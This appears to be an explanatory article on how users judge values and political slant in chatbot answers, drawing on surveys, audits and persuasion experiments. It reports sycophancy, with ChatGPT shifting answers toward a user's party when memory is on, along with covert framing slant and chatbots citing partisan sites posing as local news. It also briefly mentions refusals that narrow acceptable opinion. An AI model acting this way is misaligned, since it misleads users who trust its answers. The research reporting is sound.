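# How users judge the values built into chatbot answers

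## What it means for a chatbot's answer to carry values

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Facts alone cannot settle some of the questions people ask them, such as whether a state should execute murderers or how heavily it should tax the rich. Any answer to such a question puts some considerations first and leaves others out. The resulting viewpoint is the answer's embedded perspective, whether or not anyone intended it. When a chatbot's answers repeatedly favor the same side of an issue, researchers call this slant.

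Most studies of how users judge the values in chatbot answers took place in the United States, and most were about party politics. Their findings may not apply to other countries, or to questions about religion or how to raise a child.

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics depend a good deal on what pollsters ask. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's midterm elections, though about half use chatbots for something. This came from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. The polling centre AP-NORC got higher numbers a few weeks earlier, when it asked 2,140 adults about past use and future plans together. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide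 whom to vote for (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew's test was stricter because it counted only people who said they were already using chatbots this way. One survey found 40%, according to the Princeton study *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026). These figures may not include people who see AI-written summaries at the top of web searches, as 65% of Americans say they do at least sometimes. Chatbot use is also growing. A survey by AP-NORC and USAFacts (2026) found that 11% of adults use chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024.

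### Where the values come from

Developers build a language model in two main steps. They first train it to predict the next fragment of a passage, using an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A procedure compares each guess with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right guess more likely next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In the second step, fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of good answers. They also hire people to score competing answers, then adjust the model toward the answers those people preferred.

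Values can enter a chatbot's answers through both the training text and the scoring of answers. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul, 2026), Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan says the training text tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. The people who score answers also have their own views, and they follow guidelines that a company wrote.

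Researchers have not settled which step matters more. *MillStone* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which training on politically biased text shifted a model's output, and a comparison in which base models were relatively unbiased and fine-tuned ones leaned left. These findings are compatible, because biased text can produce a lean even if the lean of today's chatbots mostly arose later. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning moved their models' scores on a political questionnaire, but that politically rich text did not move them differently from neutral text. So a lean need not come from political text.

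Companies also write rules for their products. They deliver some of these through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user normally does not see. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes a line from the system prompt of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, that lets the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". A company's intentions do not guarantee how its model will answer. The social media site Gab advertises its model, Arya, as built on conservative principles, yet in Schaul's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

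Values can also enter an answer through the sources a chatbot finds when it searches the web, as it must for anything that happened after its training ended. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources when given the same question on the same day. About a quarter of the citations from OpenAI's GPT model were to government websites and almost a fifth were to candidates' websites, while more than half of Claude's were to news sources. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. None of this obviously helps a party, but a voter who learns mainly who is ahead gets a different idea of what an election is about than one who learns what the candidates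 propose.

Outsiders can exploit the same route. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots on topics covered by twelve "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites made to look like local newspapers. It chose six from each side. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) excerpts the analysts' account in Politico Magazine, which reports that the chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers and identified a site as partisan only once. The citation rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, which the analysts attributed to the left-leaning sites publishing much more. NewsGuard drew its questions from the sites' own coverage, so ordinary questions would presumably lead to them less often. Another reason for caution is that NewsGuard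 sells source-reliability labels, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out.

The American broadcaster NPR found something similar when it tested chatbots with questions about election races. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT picked up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) says this happened in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. When asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the "Kalamazoo Beacon", a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. ChatGPT could have given that answer without any engineer at OpenAI wanting it to.

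### One question, three answers

Take the question "Should the death penalty be abolished?" and suppose that a chatbot might return any of these three invented replies.

- "Yes. Courts have condemned people who later proved innocent, and nobody can reverse an execution. Researchers have not shown that the penalty deters murder. Most Americans support it, but popularity does not make a punishment just."
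- "No. Most Americans support the death penalty, and some murders deserve nothing less. Researchers have not shown that it deters murder, but deterrence was never the main reason for it. Courts have condemned people who later proved innocent, which is a reason to improve appeals."
- "It depends on your values. The gravest concern is error: courts have condemned people who later proved innocent. Researchers have not shown that the penalty deters murder. Supporters point out that most Americans favour it."

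All three answers contain the same facts about wrongful convictions, deterrence and public opinion. The Yes and No answers each take an explicit stance, which a reader can see at once and dispute. The It-depends answer takes no explicit stance, but its framing favours abolition. It presents error as "the gravest concern" without attributing that view to anyone, whereas it attributes the case for execution to "supporters" and reduces it to how many of them there are. It also omits the argument that many supporters would put first, that some murderers deserve to die. A reader who already knows that argument may notice its absence, but nothing in the text signals the gap to other readers, so the omission is harder to catch than a stance.

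A chatbot's refusals can also carry values. A chatbot that will write an essay for abolition but not one against it has taken a side without asserting anything. Refusing both may also have an effect, even though it looks like abstention. AI Snake Oil's 2023 article *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* raises the worry that chatbots could narrow the range of acceptable opinion by telling millions of users that certain topics are off limits.

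A chatbot can also slant its answers to agree with each user. For example, a chatbot that has learned its users' jobs from earlier conversations might give the Yes answer to a defence lawyer and the No answer to a sheriff. Its answers would have no slant when averaged over everyone, but each user would get a one-sided reply. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of independent judgment. A test that measures only the default response (what a model returns when nobody has told it to take a stance) will not detect sycophancy.

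The researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy looked for this in real accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states installed a browser extension that sent the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). With memory on, answers shifted toward the user's own party, but only by about a tenth of a point, and the results are preliminary. The tilt seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

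### Slant in a test, slant in the reader's eye, and effect

People who argue about chatbot bias often confuse three quantities. The first is the slant that a test detects when a person or program applies a fixed rule to a set of answers. The second is perceived slant, which is the slant readers report when asked. The third is the effect on users' beliefs, which researchers measure as an attitude shift, meaning the change in a person's stated view relative to a comparison group or to that person's own earlier answer.

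Measured slant, perceived slant and a change in the reader's opinion can each occur without the other two. A rule that counts arguments will classify the It-depends answer as tilted toward abolition, even if readers find it fair and keep their opinions because they already knew about wrongful convictions. A fourth answer might give both sides their best arguments at equal length. A firm supporter of execution may still think it hostile because it mentions the innocence argument at all, even though the test finds no slant. A reader who had never heard of wrongful convictions may find the same answer fair and change sides because of it. That change, which might well be called learning, involves neither measured nor perceived slant.

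A newspaper that finds one-sided answers therefore has not shown that users noticed the slant or that it changed their opinions. Those questions need other studies. A Stanford and Dartmouth team asked 10,000 Americans whether AI answers seemed slanted. To test the effect on opinions, a University of Washington team had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with a liberal, conservative or unmodified version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties leaned toward the side of the biased version they had talked to.

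### What tests of current models found

For the Washington Post, Schaul put more than two dozen political questions to six models in June 2026, with a limit of 30 words per answer, and sorted the replies by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. To check consistency, the Post repeated each question five times and had an AI model classify those replies; it agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the shares of answers with left-leaning arguments only:

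| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models both argued against the death penalty. OpenAI replied that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products. Anthropic has a point, since 30 words leave little room for a second side. But Gemini nearly always gave both sides under the same limit, so the limit cannot explain the whole pattern. The Decoder objects instead that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer there may not be a fault.

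Results from outside the United States are less consistent. *Researchers*, an April 2026 press release from the University of Copenhagen, describes how Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several leading models the statements from Danish candidate tests, the questionnaires that match voters with politicians. All the models scored at or left of the centre. The team then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend a party to each. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance disproportionately often, but also the centrist Moderates and the right-wing, free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives first. A model's own questionnaire score is therefore a poor guide to which parties its advice would help.

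Khetan and Khetan tested longer exchanges. Their benchmark has 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, each in four stages with mounting pressure to commit. Three AI judges scored eight models on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Commitment to a position, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 3.08 for a direct question to 4.47 in the staged version, so a chatbot that hedges at first may stop hedging later. However, the scenarios require a decision, which ordinary users may not. The judges also gave a deliberately balanced text a score of +15.5. Five of the seven left-leaning models averaged below 30, so perhaps half of their measured lean comes from the judges.

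### The objection from wording

An older objection to all studies that measure chatbots' opinions is that a language model may have no settled opinion to measure. In 2023, AI Snake Oil tested GPT-4, then the best model behind ChatGPT, on 62 political statements. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 84% of them when asked directly, but when told to pick a multiple-choice option, it gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. The multiple-choice format had produced most of the opinions, and hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way.

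In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They ran it in 300 set-ups that varied the wording, the answer format, the order of the options and the language, using 14 languages. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but instruction wording, language and format all moved the scores appreciably. They also found that a model that picks at random, or always takes the first option, averages exactly zero and looks like a centrist, because the design rotates the options. Kamal and colleagues note that people, by contrast, do not change their answers when a researcher reframes the same question.

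Defenders of the questionnaires reply that models lean in a consistent direction even where the size of the lean varies. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the Political Compass by arguing that models lean the same way across many different instruments. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran three questionnaires ten times each on 26 models and got nearly the same positions every time, with 96.3% of the models on the libertarian left. But they used a standardised prompt throughout, so this consistency does not answer the objection, which concerns what happens when the prompt changes. They also cast doubt on the word "libertarian", because scores on the social axis had almost no correlation with a separate measure of attitudes to authority (0.05) and a fairly strong negative correlation with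 cultural progressivism (−0.64).

The defenders seem right about the direction of the lean. Default responses have leaned left across questionnaires, languages and wordings, and again in the Post's open questions, which had no fixed options to choose from. The size of the lean is harder to establish, and a claim that a model sits a certain number of points left of centre means little without the exact prompt.

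Even a good test may not capture the answers users see. Most researchers reach models through the developer interface, or API, which bypasses the consumer app and its hidden system prompt. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems through both the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts did not reliably close the gap. Their benchmarks covered general ability, social bias and sycophancy but not party politics, so the size of the gap on that topic is unknown. Companies also update models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so a result can become outdated even if the product's name stays the same.

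### Terms for reading the experiments

One imaginary experiment can illustrate the handful of methods that studies of users rely on. Suppose researchers want to know whether the Yes answer changes minds about the death penalty. They recruit 2,000 people and use a computer to randomly assign half to read the Yes answer and half to read a chatbot's advice on houseplants. Because of this random assignment, the two groups differ only in what they read, apart from chance differences. The houseplant readers are the control group. Without them, the researchers could not tell the effect of the answer from that of, say, a wrongful conviction in that week's news.

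Before collecting any data, the researchers preregister the study by filing a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses, which makes it harder to try twenty analyses and publish only the one that worked. They also ask participants whether the text they read favoured abolition. This manipulation check shows whether the slant came across as intended. If it did not, and participants' opinions did not change, the researchers cannot tell whether slant is harmless or this text was too mild.

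If 46% of those who read the Yes answer end up favouring abolition, against 40% of the control group, the estimated effect is six points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about two points to ten. The method used to compute that interval would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. If the interval included zero, the data would be compatible with no effect. A poll's margin of error works the same way. With AP-NORC's margin of 2.9 points, its 21% figure has a range of about 18% to 24%.

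A standardised effect expresses a difference in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of five points is an effect of 0.2. Standardised effects let readers compare studies that used different scales. In the Princeton audit, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The comparison fails when studies use standard deviations of different quantities. Khetan and Khetan report an effect of 2.5 for the rise in commitment during role-play, but they divided by the standard deviation of the changes rather than the scores, so their figure does not mean that the effect was 25 times the one in Princeton.

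## Whether people see chatbots as neutral tools

Perceived neutrality is a user's belief that a chatbot has no side or motive of its own. It tends to come with two other beliefs, that the chatbot's answers are balanced and that they are accurate. Each of the three can be true without the others. A bathroom scale has no motives and may still read two kilos heavy. The It-depends answer on the death penalty contained no false statement and required no motive to produce, yet it leaned toward abolition. So a user who thinks "it's only a computer, so it must be fair" is mistaken, because a lack of motives does not guarantee balance.

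Most participants interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different genders see ChatGPT, could tell a bias from a hallucination, which is a confident statement of something false. But a reputation for accuracy can also make an AI system seem less biased. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026) reports that participants rated a more accurate AI fact-checker as less biased, though the effect was small (a correlation of 0.11). A fuller description, which called the system industry-leading as well as 97% accurate, also lowered perceived bias.

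How users judge an answer also depends on what they take the chatbot to be. Those who treat it as an instrument, like a calculator, will blame a strange answer on a fault, while those who treat it as a mouthpiece for its maker will ask who owns the company and what the owner wants. Others may treat it as an adviser and expect judgment and good will, or as a speaker with its own views and argue with it as they would with a colleague. Users most easily see a chatbot as neutral when they treat it as an instrument, but an adviser can seem neutral too. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) argues that people who consult chatbots about health, money or relationships experience the answers as neutral and understanding, although nobody is accountable for the advice. The paper is a conceptual essay by staff of an AI company, but it cites a preregistered experiment on 50 dilemmas from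 newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced than the columnists' but still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

Many people may not have settled on any of these views. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans which way ChatGPT leans politically. Most of those who had read nothing about its bias beforehand had no strong opinion, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought it was neutral.

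### The argument from neutrality

A common worry about chatbots rests on perceived neutrality. It goes roughly like this:

1. People assume that machines have no agenda.
2. People lower their guard with a source that they think has no agenda.
3. Therefore a chatbot's viewpoint passes more easily than the same viewpoint would from a person.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbot design, that political bias and excessive agreeableness can influence users without their knowledge, through a tool they regard as neutral.

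By the same reasoning, chatbots could be unusually good at correcting false beliefs as well as at spreading a slant. A chatbot is neither a Democrat nor a Republican, so a correction from it may not provoke the suspicion that a partisan feels toward the other side. People may also find it less embarrassing to admit a mistake to a machine.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else about machines makes people warier of them. A user might think a chatbot has no agenda but is ignorant, or might resent being lectured by a computer. Either reaction could outweigh the benefit of seeming impartial.

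### Do people assume that machines have no agenda?

Communication researchers call this assumption the machine heuristic. People who use this mental shortcut judge an output by what they believe machines are like (precise, unemotional, impartial) instead of examining the output itself. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* describes it as a shortcut by which people ascribe accuracy or a lack of bias to an algorithm that performs certain tasks.

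Some of the best evidence that people see AI as neutral comes from the workplace. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, 177 students at an Asian university imagined that they were interns in a dispute at work, which either a human resources manager or an AI then decided. Choi and Chao expected the decision-maker to matter little to winners, who rarely ask how they won, but more to losers. Across the experiments, participants who received an unfavourable decision judged the AI fairer than the human and reacted less negatively to it. Choi and Chao favour the explanation that people see machines as unemotional and emotion as a source of bias.

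In their last, preregistered experiment, Choi and Chao reminded some participants that AI can be biased, which narrowed the fairness gap between AI and human. They also cite earlier work in which people who expected discrimination preferred to be evaluated by an algorithm until they learned that it had been trained on past human judgments. The machine heuristic therefore looks like a starting assumption that people revise when they have a reason to.

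A dispute between interns also differs greatly from a question about abortion. Fairness in a workplace is largely a matter of applying the same rule to everyone, and people expect machines to be good at that. A contested moral question has no agreed rule to apply. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* also reviews research on algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over a machine, which people show for subjective tasks and moral decisions because they think machines lack minds and feelings. The machine heuristic should therefore be weakest on the questions where an embedded perspective matters most.

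Studies of news conflict on whether people see AI as more neutral than human sources. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, cite experiments in which Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were attributed to an AI instead of a person. But Zoizner et al. (2025) found that people judged AI-attributed news as negatively as news from outlets on the other political side, both in how much they trusted it and in how willing they were to read it. This held whatever they thought of AI in general. The different comparisons may explain some of the conflict. A Republican who distrusts journalists may see an AI as fairer than a journalist but not as good as a favourite conservative outlet.

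Ballot and colleagues then found the opposite of the machine heuristic in their own experiment. They recruited 554 people from the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the Covid-19 vaccine, and asked each to describe a related conspiracy theory that they believed. In two of the three groups, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. One group knew it was talking to an AI. The other thought it was talking to a person, described as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. Participants then rated their partner's neutrality on statements such as whether its reasoning "is influenced by bias". Those who knew their partner was an AI rated it as less neutral than those who thought it was a person, by about half a standard deviation.

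Ballot and colleagues suggest that bad experiences and bad press have made people more suspicious of chatbots since researchers first described the machine heuristic. They also doubt that the heuristic, which researchers studied in news recommendation systems, applies to chatbots. A more mundane explanation is that trainees and students seem unusually harmless, so the experiment measured how neutral they looked. In any case, the premise that people see machines as impartial is too broad. People often see a machine as impartial when it applies rules to them, but not reliably when it argues with them.

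### The same chatbot under different labels

According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), people saw chatbots as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading than human sources, so they resisted opposing views less. The study also found preliminary evidence that an opposing message from a chatbot reduced hostility toward the other side. But being open to an opposing view is different from adopting it, and someone may read an argument for open borders calmly and still reject it.

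There are also signs that people are less guarded with chatbots in ordinary use. Technion's *Who says that’s true?* describes research in which people got information by talking to a bot. Almost none of them challenged it, asked it for evidence or tried to find out why it had chosen its sources. But people may question a librarian just as little, and without that comparison the finding cannot show that they question machines less.

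In a preregistered experiment with 955 participants, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on whether people think it is an AI. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. The same model, GPT-4o, then argued against each belief for two rounds. The researchers randomly told participants that they were talking to an AI or to an "expert", and separately varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

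A small study can miss a real difference, so Boissin and colleagues also computed a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. It favoured a model without label or style by more than 500,000 to one. That figure overstates the evidence against a label effect, because the other model contained six additional terms for label, style and their combinations, and a Bayes factor penalises every term that does not help explain the data. Still, the result makes a large label effect unlikely.

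Some participants did not believe the label. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in words that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The bigger problem is that an expert has authority that a chatbot may lack. If the chatbot gained from seeming impartial and the expert gained from seeming knowledgeable, the two could do equally well.

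*Artificial Influence?*, by Natasha Goel and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment with 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone in the treated groups talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds, but some thought they were talking to an expert and others to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. ChatGPT under its own name reduced certainty no more than the supposed fellow respondent, who had an evident side and no special knowledge, so the experiment showed no advantage from seeming neutral. The supposed expert did reduce certainty more. In all, 29% of participants switched to the accurate version of the belief.

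Goel and colleagues also asked participants how objective and how knowledgeable they considered AI. Those who rated it highly were not detectably more persuadable by ChatGPT. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, an article about the research, Goel (2025) explains the reasoning behind the question, which is that people open up to sources that seem knowledgeable and free of personal interests. The null result counts against this idea, but not decisively. DiGiuseppe and Robison object that the experiment measured beliefs about neutrality without manipulating them. People who consider AI objective may differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences could hide an effect.

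In the Covid experiment, the label had the opposite effect from the one the argument predicts. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI lost 7 points of confidence in their conspiracy theory, while those who thought they were talking to a human lost nearly twice as much. A control group that chatted about the fire department hardly changed. Using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by a third variable, Ballot and colleagues estimated that the higher perceived neutrality of the human accounted for 3.9 points of additional persuasion. The experiment therefore supports the second premise, that people are less guarded with a source that seems neutral, but contradicts the first.

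There are reasons to treat this finding with caution. Participants rated neutrality after the debate, so resisting persuasion may have led some to call their partner biased, rather than the reverse. The researchers also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left an unusually trusting group under the human label. Finally, they had a second AI rewrite the messages in a more human tone, which made the messages less polite, and bluntness may be more jarring from a chatbot than from a student.

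*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports a contrary result. People who thought they had debated an AI moved further toward their opponent's position than people who thought they had debated a human. Their odds of greater agreement were 37% higher, with a confidence interval from 3% to 83%. But participants guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI, and the researchers did not randomly assign that belief. A debater who writes fluently and cites many facts may well persuade people and also make them suspect a machine.

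### What a weak label effect means

Taken together, the label experiments do not show that a chatbot's argument persuades people more than the same argument from a human. The conclusion of the argument from neutrality therefore seems to be wrong, at least for open attempts to correct false beliefs.

This is less reassuring than it may sound. Boissin and colleagues attribute the persuasion to the facts and evidence in the messages, and think a human expert with the same facts would do equally well. Few humans could assemble those facts as fast. If the facts and evidence are what persuade people, a slanted chatbot can change minds without a reputation for neutrality, and losing that reputation will not make it harmless. Goel similarly argues that influence based on AI's good name would be fragile, since the public could change its mind about AI, while influence based on the quality of the messages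 is cheap and available to anyone who wants to spread a falsehood.

A weak effect from labeling a source as "AI" does not show that beliefs about neutrality have no effect, because the label changes several beliefs at once. It may make a source seem less motivated but also less expert or less caring, with little net effect. To isolate the effect of perceived neutrality, researchers have to change that belief alone. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closer to this by telling some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. This made ChatGPT less persuasive, but most of its persuasive effect remained.

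The experiments also leave out the questions that this argument is usually about. Goel contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens with the attitude that there is too much immigration. Evidence can refute the claim, but the attitude may rest on views about fairness or national identity. All of the belief-correction experiments used claims that evidence can refute and on which experts largely agree. In all of them, the chatbot also argued openly against something the participant had just said they believed. People in that position know that someone is trying to change their minds, so they are presumably already on guard, whoever the opponent is. Nothing similar alerts a reader of the It-depends answer. If a machine's apparent neutrality does help a viewpoint go unchallenged, this seems most likely to happen in answers like that one, and label experiments built around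 a debate cannot detect it.

### When a chatbot speaks for its user

Besides serving as an outside source, a chatbot can claim to speak for the user, as when it drafts a letter for them, and then the user hardly wants it to be neutral. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied how people react to this with a set of interview exercises called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit. Twenty participants chatted for several weeks with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to talk like a good friend. It was given no instructions to look for values. In long interviews afterwards, the researchers showed each participant what an AI had inferred from the chats.

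In one exercise, participants rated four unlabelled answers to the same question on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). An AI had written one answer based on the participant's chats, one based on a values questionnaire the participant had filled in, one as a random persona, and one as a person with opposite values. Participants could tell their own values from opposite ones, but less clearly on public questions than on personal ones. On personal questions, such as what love means, the answer based on their chats averaged 4.83 and the opposite one 2.27. The averages were 4.80 and 2.85 on what the wealthy owe to society, and 4.95 and 3.10 on whether a thriving society needs strong communities or individual freedom more.

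After the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but only seven agreed that it can have them. Those who accepted only the first claim were describing something like an ideal adviser, which understands what matters to people but has no stake in it. Users can evidently think that an AI has no values of its own and still distrust the company behind it, since 17 of the 20 worried about companies using such technology to build profiles of people's values. One participant said that Day had seemed like a person but that in the background it "was taking notes".

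When the AI filled in the values questionnaire on participants' behalf, it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. One participant noticed something similar in an earlier exercise, where the system seemed to rank technology and mathematics above subjects that had never come up in the chats. Even so, five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's chart of their values to the one based on their own answers. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, concludes that the AI reshaped how participants saw themselves. That is a strong claim for a study with no control group and only 20 participants, mostly in their early twenties, whom the researchers recruited through their own networks. Still, the study raises the possibility that a chatbot could present its built-in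 perspective to users as a description of what they already think.

### Who sees bias

People start with different beliefs about chatbots, so their ratings of bias partly reflect their own attitudes. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people who trusted AI less saw more bias in the fact-checker (a correlation of 0.26), and their own stance on the issue influenced their judgment of its bias more than it did for people who trusted AI more.

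Experience also affects whether people see chatbots as neutral. Stereotypes were the bias that participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* noticed most often in ChatGPT's answers, especially assumptions about gender, and some noticed bias against non-binary people. Others had never encountered bias themselves but had heard of it from friends or on Reddit. Participants generally found bias more apparent when a prompt was vague or concerned gender or race. One explained that a vague prompt makes the model "rely on assumptions". Presumably, users have less reason to notice an assumption that fits them. Another participant doubted that there was one right standard, since what is "unfair to me may be fair to you".

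People can also notice a bias without minding it. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) reports an experiment on other machine-learning systems, a game in which participants chose between a fair model and a biased one. Non-binary participants chose the fair model 64.6% of the time, women 56.0% and men 41.5%. When the researchers excluded cases in which the bias favoured the chooser's own gender, the figures were 78.8% for women and 56.4% for men. Much of the apparent tolerance for bias therefore came from people who benefited from it. The players could see each model's past performance for men and for women, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty usually sees a single answer.

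## Political slant as users perceive it

Perceived slant is the political tilt that readers report when asked about a particular text, so they don't need a general opinion about chatbots to report it. Someone with no view on which way ChatGPT leans may still find one of its answers about gun control lopsided.

A chatbot's answer on whether a state should execute murderers can't be checked against a correct one, as its arithmetic can, so anyone who calls the answer slanted has to choose a standard to judge it by. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of US voters. A comparison like this can place a model on a line from left to right, but it can't establish whether being neutral means matching the average voter, the average judge or the midpoint between the parties.

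The political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University let the public judge whether chatbot answers are politically slanted. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that contested political questions have no "ground truth", so researchers can only measure how biased answers are relative to one another. He also thinks that users' perceptions matter most, because they determine whether Americans will trust AI on politics. This second reason would hold even if there were a ground truth, since people react to the bias they see. It justifies measuring perceptions, but an answer that most people see as fair may still be unfair.

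### How 180,126 judgments became a score

In May 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall released their first results from putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, gives two examples, which each name two options and favour neither: whether the United States should enact additional tariffs, and whether it should significantly raise the federal minimum wage or leave it alone.

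The researchers then showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments, an average of 18 each. The readers did not know which models had written the answers, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, so a dislike of Elon Musk or OpenAI is unlikely to have influenced them. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says the readers had to decide whether one answer was more biased, both were, or neither was, and in which direction.

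Most people find it easier to say which of two answers leans more than to put a number on either. But that question alone would only rank the 24 models, and a ranking wouldn't show whether they all lean heavily the same way. The "both" and "neither" options, together with the question about direction, provide a zero point that represents no slant.

To score a model, the researchers averaged the judgments of its answers. Fox Business reports a score of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where negative numbers mean a tilt toward the Democrats. Suppose a judgment counts as −1 if the reader saw a Democratic slant, +1 for a Republican slant and 0 for none. If 30 of 100 readers saw a Democratic slant, 13 a Republican one and 57 none, the average would be (−30 + 13) / 100 = −0.17. It would be the same if 17 saw a Democratic slant and 83 saw none. So the score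 alone doesn't show how many readers saw a slant or whether they disagreed about its direction.

On either reading, −0.17 is far from −1. o3 stood out for its consistency, since readers perceived a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. For Gemini, they perceived a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21. Counting topics makes a slant look larger than averaging does, because a slight but reliable slant counts as much as a blatant one.

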